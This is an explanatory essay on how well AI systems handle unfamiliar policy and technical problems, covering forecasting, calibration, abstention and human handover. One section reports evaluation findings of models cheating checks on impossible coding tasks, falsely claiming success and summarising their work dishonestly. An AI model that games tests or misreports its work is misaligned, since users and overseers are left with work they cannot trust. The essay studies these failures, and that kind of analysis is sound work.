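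A second comparison, ForecastBench, gives a similar result for AI systems and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In April 2026 the superforecasters still had a clear lead on questions taken from prediction markets, many of which concern one-off events. By July an AI system was slightly ahead of them on those questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison requires a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. That criticism is fair, but the Metaculus result also shows near parity and doesn't depend on old human forecasts.

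It is less clear how far this skill extends to new policy. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment points out that ForecastBench contains only yes-or-no questions, and that those with known answers so far are mostly short-term. Someone also had to decide what to ask and how to determine the right answer. A minister considering an unprecedented policy has to do that work first, and good forecasts won't help if they predict the wrong outcome.

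Policy choices also depend on what would happen under each option. Suppose an AI system recommends one pension reform over another because it predicts that the first has a 60% chance of keeping the scheme solvent and the second a 40% chance. If the government adopts the first, it will eventually learn whether that reform worked, but not whether the second would have. The system's estimate for the first could be accurate even if the second was the better choice. A strong record on ordinary forecasts is some evidence that the system's advice is good, because both require understanding how events unfold, but it doesn't test the comparison between the two reforms.

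### What governments give AI to do

Most known uses of AI in policy work involve reading and drafting. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool sorted the responses into themes, and officials checked its work. This task is fairly well charted, since people can check the themes against a sample of the responses.

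Other governments have gone further. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help write and revise laws. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations. An official can check a draft for legal errors but not how it will affect road or air safety. Albania gave an AI system the title of minister for public procurement in September 2025, though the prime minister remained responsible for it.

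In these cases people kept the formal power to decide, which fits the view that they mostly delegate work they can check. However, analysis is hard to separate from decision-making. If an AI system narrows a hundred possible policies to three and a minister picks one, the minister has made the decision without seeing the other 97. An error in the narrowing would be hard to find later, and official accounts wouldn't list the narrowing as a decision by AI.

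### Many new decisions in a short time

Besides taking on existing decisions, AI may increase the number of unfamiliar ones that someone has to make. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI capable of speeding up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. This would force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Their examples include how to handle new weapons of mass destruction, who may claim resources in space, and whether some digital beings deserve moral consideration.

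The pace of decisions would matter even if each were no harder than before. Suppose a century of progress normally brings 20 unprecedented decisions, one every five years, and the results of each take ten years to appear. A government knows how the first decision turned out by the time it makes the third. If the same 20 decisions arrive within five years, it has to make them all before seeing any results. AI might detect some effects sooner, but not all of them.

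In the earlier model of charting, new kinds of problem would appear faster and a smaller fraction of the old ones would become charted each year, both of which raise the uncharted share. This strengthens the case that errors will remain common, because it no longer depends on users seeking out stranger work. But it does depend on the forecast of very rapid progress, and on that progress reaching society quickly. If laws, factories and public opinion slow the adoption of new technologies, the decisions will be more spread out.

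MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some of these decisions can't wait for future AI systems, and that people should start preparing now. They also expect AI to create opportunities to improve collective decision-making. For example, better forecasts could warn governments earlier, and AI could help negotiators reach an agreement or monitor whether each side keeps to it. Governments could also use AI to identify which decisions they can safely postpone.

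Such help may not arrive soon enough. Forecasting tools have improved within months, but a parliament may take years to change how it works. The technology may therefore create decisions before governments have institutions that can handle them.

### Compared with the people who would otherwise decide

Human experts also lack practice on unprecedented problems, so none of this shows that people would do better on their own. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 short-term questions that researchers could score by mid-2025, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. If AI systems now match superforecasters, they may well match many of the specialists governments consult.

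An AI adviser that is often wrong can therefore still be better than whoever would otherwise decide. But this compares them on a single decision, and many governments may use the same few AI systems. Suppose ten governments face the same new problem. If each decides independently and has a 40% chance of being wrong, four will be wrong on average, and the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 10,000. If all ten follow one AI system with a 30% chance of being wrong, the average falls to three, but there is a 30% chance that every government makes the same mistake. They would also lose the chance to learn from a neighbour that chose differently.

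Real governments also copy one another, so they are less independent than this example assumes. The danger comes from relying on a single source of advice, whether human or artificial. Hurricane forecasters already do better by combining AI with physics-based models that fail in different ways, then applying their own judgment. Governments could likewise combine AI and human advisers on a new policy, but they would have to guess how much weight to give each because they would have no regular outcomes to compare.

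## Whether a system can tell when it is out of its depth

A government can make good use of an adviser who is often wrong, as long as the adviser knows which answers are doubtful, and the same is true of AI. A system that recognises an uncharted problem can decline it, ask for help or suggest a smaller step. For example, if officials ask for a national plan against a new disease, it might reply that the plan depends on how the disease spreads, which nobody knows yet, and propose a two-week study first. Without that warning, the officials could act on a mistaken plan because it would look just like a good one. If systems can reliably recognise and flag such problems, people can give them stranger ones without suffering many more errors.

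Suppose a system attempts 100 hard tasks and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. If it flags 30 of the wrong answers as doubtful and none of the right ones, 70 answers remain unflagged, of which 10 are wrong. The error rate on unflagged work falls from 40% to 14%, and the user unknowingly acts on a quarter as many mistakes. If the system also flags 20 correct answers, the error rate on the remaining 50 is 20%, and somebody has to check 20 answers that were fine. Flagging 50 answers at random would leave the error rate at about 40%, since about 20 of the other 50 would be wrong.

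### Confidence and accuracy

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Suppose a system gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and another 100 with 60% confidence. It is well calibrated if about 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are right. If only 70 and 40 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points in each group.

Even that overconfident system could flag many of its worst answers, because it makes more mistakes when it is less confident. By contrast, a system that reports 75% confidence in all 200 answers and gets 150 right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which 50 are wrong. To flag mistakes, a system needs to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

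Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured both properties on tasks such as detecting deception and judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They chose tasks that AI models often got wrong but that had reliable answers. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, a Claude Sonnet model had stated more confidence in the right one about 73% of the time, and a Gemini model about 68%, compared with 50% by chance. Adjusting the models' confidence to match their past accuracy improved calibration but didn't necessarily help to identify errors. For example, changing every 90% to 70% and every 60% to 40% can make the numbers accurate, but the answers are still ranked in the same order of confidence.

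A system can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, and 900 are right. If 950 of the tasks were charted and it got 880 of those right, it got only 20 of the 50 uncharted ones right, an error rate of 60%. Shi and colleagues found a milder version of this when their adjustment narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy across all tasks but left a gap of 14 to 18 percentage points within individual datasets. A company that calibrates a system on its customers' usual requests therefore can't assume that it will be well calibrated on unusual ones.

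### Admitting ignorance

More knowledgeable models aren't always more willing to admit what they don't know. AA-Omniscience tests models on 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law and health, and lets them abstain. Among the questions a model doesn't get right, it measures the share the model answered wrongly, rather than abstaining or being only partly wrong. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports that this share was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 was also leading general rankings at the time.

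Suppose one model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and answers 86% of the rest wrongly, while another knows only 50 and answers 36% of the rest wrongly. The first makes 34 mistakes and the second makes 18. Training can change how readily a model abstains, so strong models won't always have a high rate of wrong answers on questions they don't know.

Experts know the answers to all of these questions. There is less evidence about material that is unfamiliar to everyone, and that evidence isn't encouraging. The models Zhang tested on invented physics usually failed to report their own errors.

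### When Claude stops to ask

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions also increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may affect the figures.

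Complex tasks also have more steps at which a question can arise. If Claude had no sense of its own limits and asked a question at a random 2% of steps, it would have an 18% chance of asking at least one in a ten-step task and a 45% chance in a 30-step task.

By Claude's own classification, 35% of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, 13% clarified a vague request, 12% asked for passwords or other access, and 11% sought approval. These stops, about 71% of the total, were for things the user could supply. Another 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results. The lack of a known method was not among these common reasons. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, so Claude had probably carried on without something it needed.

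Asking more often isn't a complete solution, because an agent that stops at every gap in its plan loses most of the independence that makes it useful. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* notes that an agent can research some of these gaps, while others depend on preferences that only the user can settle. Uncharted problems add a harder kind of gap, which neither research nor the user can fill.

### Tasks that nobody could complete

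When a task is impossible, the right response is to report that it can't be done. Bowkis and colleagues cite two failures on such tasks, cheating by Claude Opus 4.7 and false reports of success by GPT-5.5. Both examples come from system cards, the reports that AI companies publish with new models.

In Anthropic's version, testers give the model programming tasks that it cannot complete honestly and count how often it tries to cheat the automatic checks, for example by writing a program that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. They then repeat the exercise with an instruction not to cheat. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* gives the results for five models.

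| Model | Cheating rate by default | Cheating rate with the instruction | Fall in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% | 32.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 17.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% | 12.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 7.5 |

All ten rates are multiples of 2.5%, as 40 attempts per model would produce. If so, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is only three attempts. The fall from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is harder to explain by chance. An instruction can't make an impossible task possible, so Opus 4.7 must often have been able to stop without cheating. It probably noticed that the honest route was failing. The 45% figure is therefore weak evidence that the model can't recognise its limits and stronger evidence that it doesn't always admit them, though either way the failure is hidden from the user.

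Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always help. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of results for Mythos Preview, also covers impossible tasks in which a model operates a computer through its screen. When testers told the models not to cheat, Mythos Preview's cheating rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, but the older Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

The 29% rate of false reports for GPT-5.5 comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. It set an impossible programming task and counted how often the model lied about completing it. The previous version, GPT-5.4, lied in 7% of samples. GPT-5.6 wasn't clearly better behaved than GPT-5.5, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that it was more inclined to go beyond what users intended in programming tasks.

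More recent models have done much better on related tests, although these don't measure quite the same thing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task oversteps its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without OpenAI's product safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 summarised its programming work dishonestly 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Rates have both risen and fallen between versions, so they probably depend on how a company trains each model as well as on how capable it is.

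OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because the model may realise it is being tested. Even if it doesn't, a model that never fails in 100 independent attempts could have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Testers can also tell that a claim of success is false only because they made the task impossible themselves. With an uncharted problem, they may not know whether anyone could have solved it.

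### Passing doubtful cases to people

A system that recognises a doubtful answer can pass the case to a person, but this helps only if the person does better. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested such handovers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using GPT-5-mini, a small model, and people recruited online. The model alone got 68.9% of 952 test questions right. Using its confidence to decide when to take the people's answer instead raised this to 69.3%, about four more right answers. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was a poor guide to when people should take over.

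Very low confidence did indicate likely error, since the model got only 37.7% right on the questions in each dataset where it was least confident. But people working without help got only 28.4% of these questions right, so passing them all to people would have lost about nine right answers in every hundred. Specialists would probably have done better, but there may be none for an uncharted problem.

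Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement in their larger study of 3,957 tasks. Groups of three people got 62.5% right and Sonnet got 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-AI pairings. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination in hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below using only the better source.

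Groups that saw the AI's suggestions were less useful as a check on it. On questions Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, while groups that saw three candidate answers from the AI were right 20.6% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same, because the groups that saw suggestions did better on questions Sonnet got right. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove the suggestions caused the difference. They propose asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's advice, which might preserve more of their corrections.

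Rules based on confidence can also miss mistakes, since a confidently wrong answer may never reach a person. Checking a random sample of confident answers partly addresses this. If 500 of 10,000 confident answers are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten mistakes, enough for a rough estimate of how often the system is confidently wrong. But the people checking have to recognise the mistakes, which they often can't do on uncharted work.

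Telling people that an answer is doubtful can still help when they have no better answer. They might postpone the decision, or choose an option they can reverse.

### Dangers that nobody has a concept for

Juggins worries that a system at the edge of its ability may not even know what kind of thing could go wrong, because it may lack the concepts it needs to understand the danger. It would then misjudge the risk however carefully it reasoned. In the discussion under *superintelligent ai will make mistakes*, Juggins imagines a superintelligent AI getting some very advanced physics wrong and killing people by accident, and doesn't expect people to be able to recognise its errors.

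Something similar happened with X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered in 1895. A careful experimenter in 1896 might have listed electric shocks and broken glass among the dangers, but could not have listed damage to DNA, because nobody yet knew what DNA did. Clarence Dally, an assistant to Thomas Edison, regularly tested X-ray tubes on his own hands and died of cancer in 1904. An experimenter could have been perfectly calibrated about every danger on the list and still have missed the risk of cancer.

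A system may notice that something is unfamiliar without understanding it. An experimenter in 1896 did not need a theory of cancer to realise that hardly anyone had exposed living tissue to X-rays before. That year the engineer Elihu Thomson deliberately exposed one finger to an X-ray tube for half an hour a day over several days. The finger became painful and swollen, and Thomson warned others. His trial revealed a danger that nobody could yet explain, and it injured only one finger. But burns appear within weeks and cancers take years, so a cautious trial mainly reveals harms that appear soon.

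Simple software can detect some kinds of unfamiliarity. A program could have flagged the bad forecasts from the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms by comparing each new storm's starting strength with the training data. It would not have needed any information about how strong storms behave. This check works only when the program measures the new feature, so it fails when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that nobody thought to record.

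One commenter on Juggins's essay applies the reply to an extreme case. A system can't simulate a more intelligent successor, but it can recognize this limit and plan for longer before building one. The commenter argues that since the universe might last a trillion years, almost nothing would be lost by waiting another thousand. Delay is rarely so harmless. A government facing an epidemic can't wait, and a company with rivals may believe that it can't either. Almost every task is also new in some respect, so a system that stopped at anything unfamiliar would seldom finish its work.

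### Which kinds of ignorance a test can detect

Testers can find out whether a system notices its ignorance most easily when they know what it is missing.

| What the system lacks | How to test whether it notices |
| --- | --- |
| Information that the user has | Leave a necessary detail out of the task and see whether the system asks for it |
| A fact that experts know | Ask questions with known answers and allow it to abstain |
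| Any way to do the task | Set an impossible task and see whether it reports failure |
| An outcome that nobody knows yet | Record its confidence and wait for the outcome |
| A concept that people have | Keep the concept out of its training data |
| A concept that nobody has | No direct test exists |

The closest test of Juggins's worry would be to keep a concept out of the training data. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before 1895, describe X-rays to it and ask how to use them safely. The model would pass if it pointed out that nobody knew what the rays did to living tissue and suggested limiting exposure until somebody found out, even if it didn't predict cancer. Existing models trained only on old texts are much weaker than the leading systems, so a failure wouldn't prove much. A pass would show that a system can notice a danger it can't explain, but it would be weaker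 evidence about concepts that nobody has yet, because researchers can build such a test only around dangers that people now understand.
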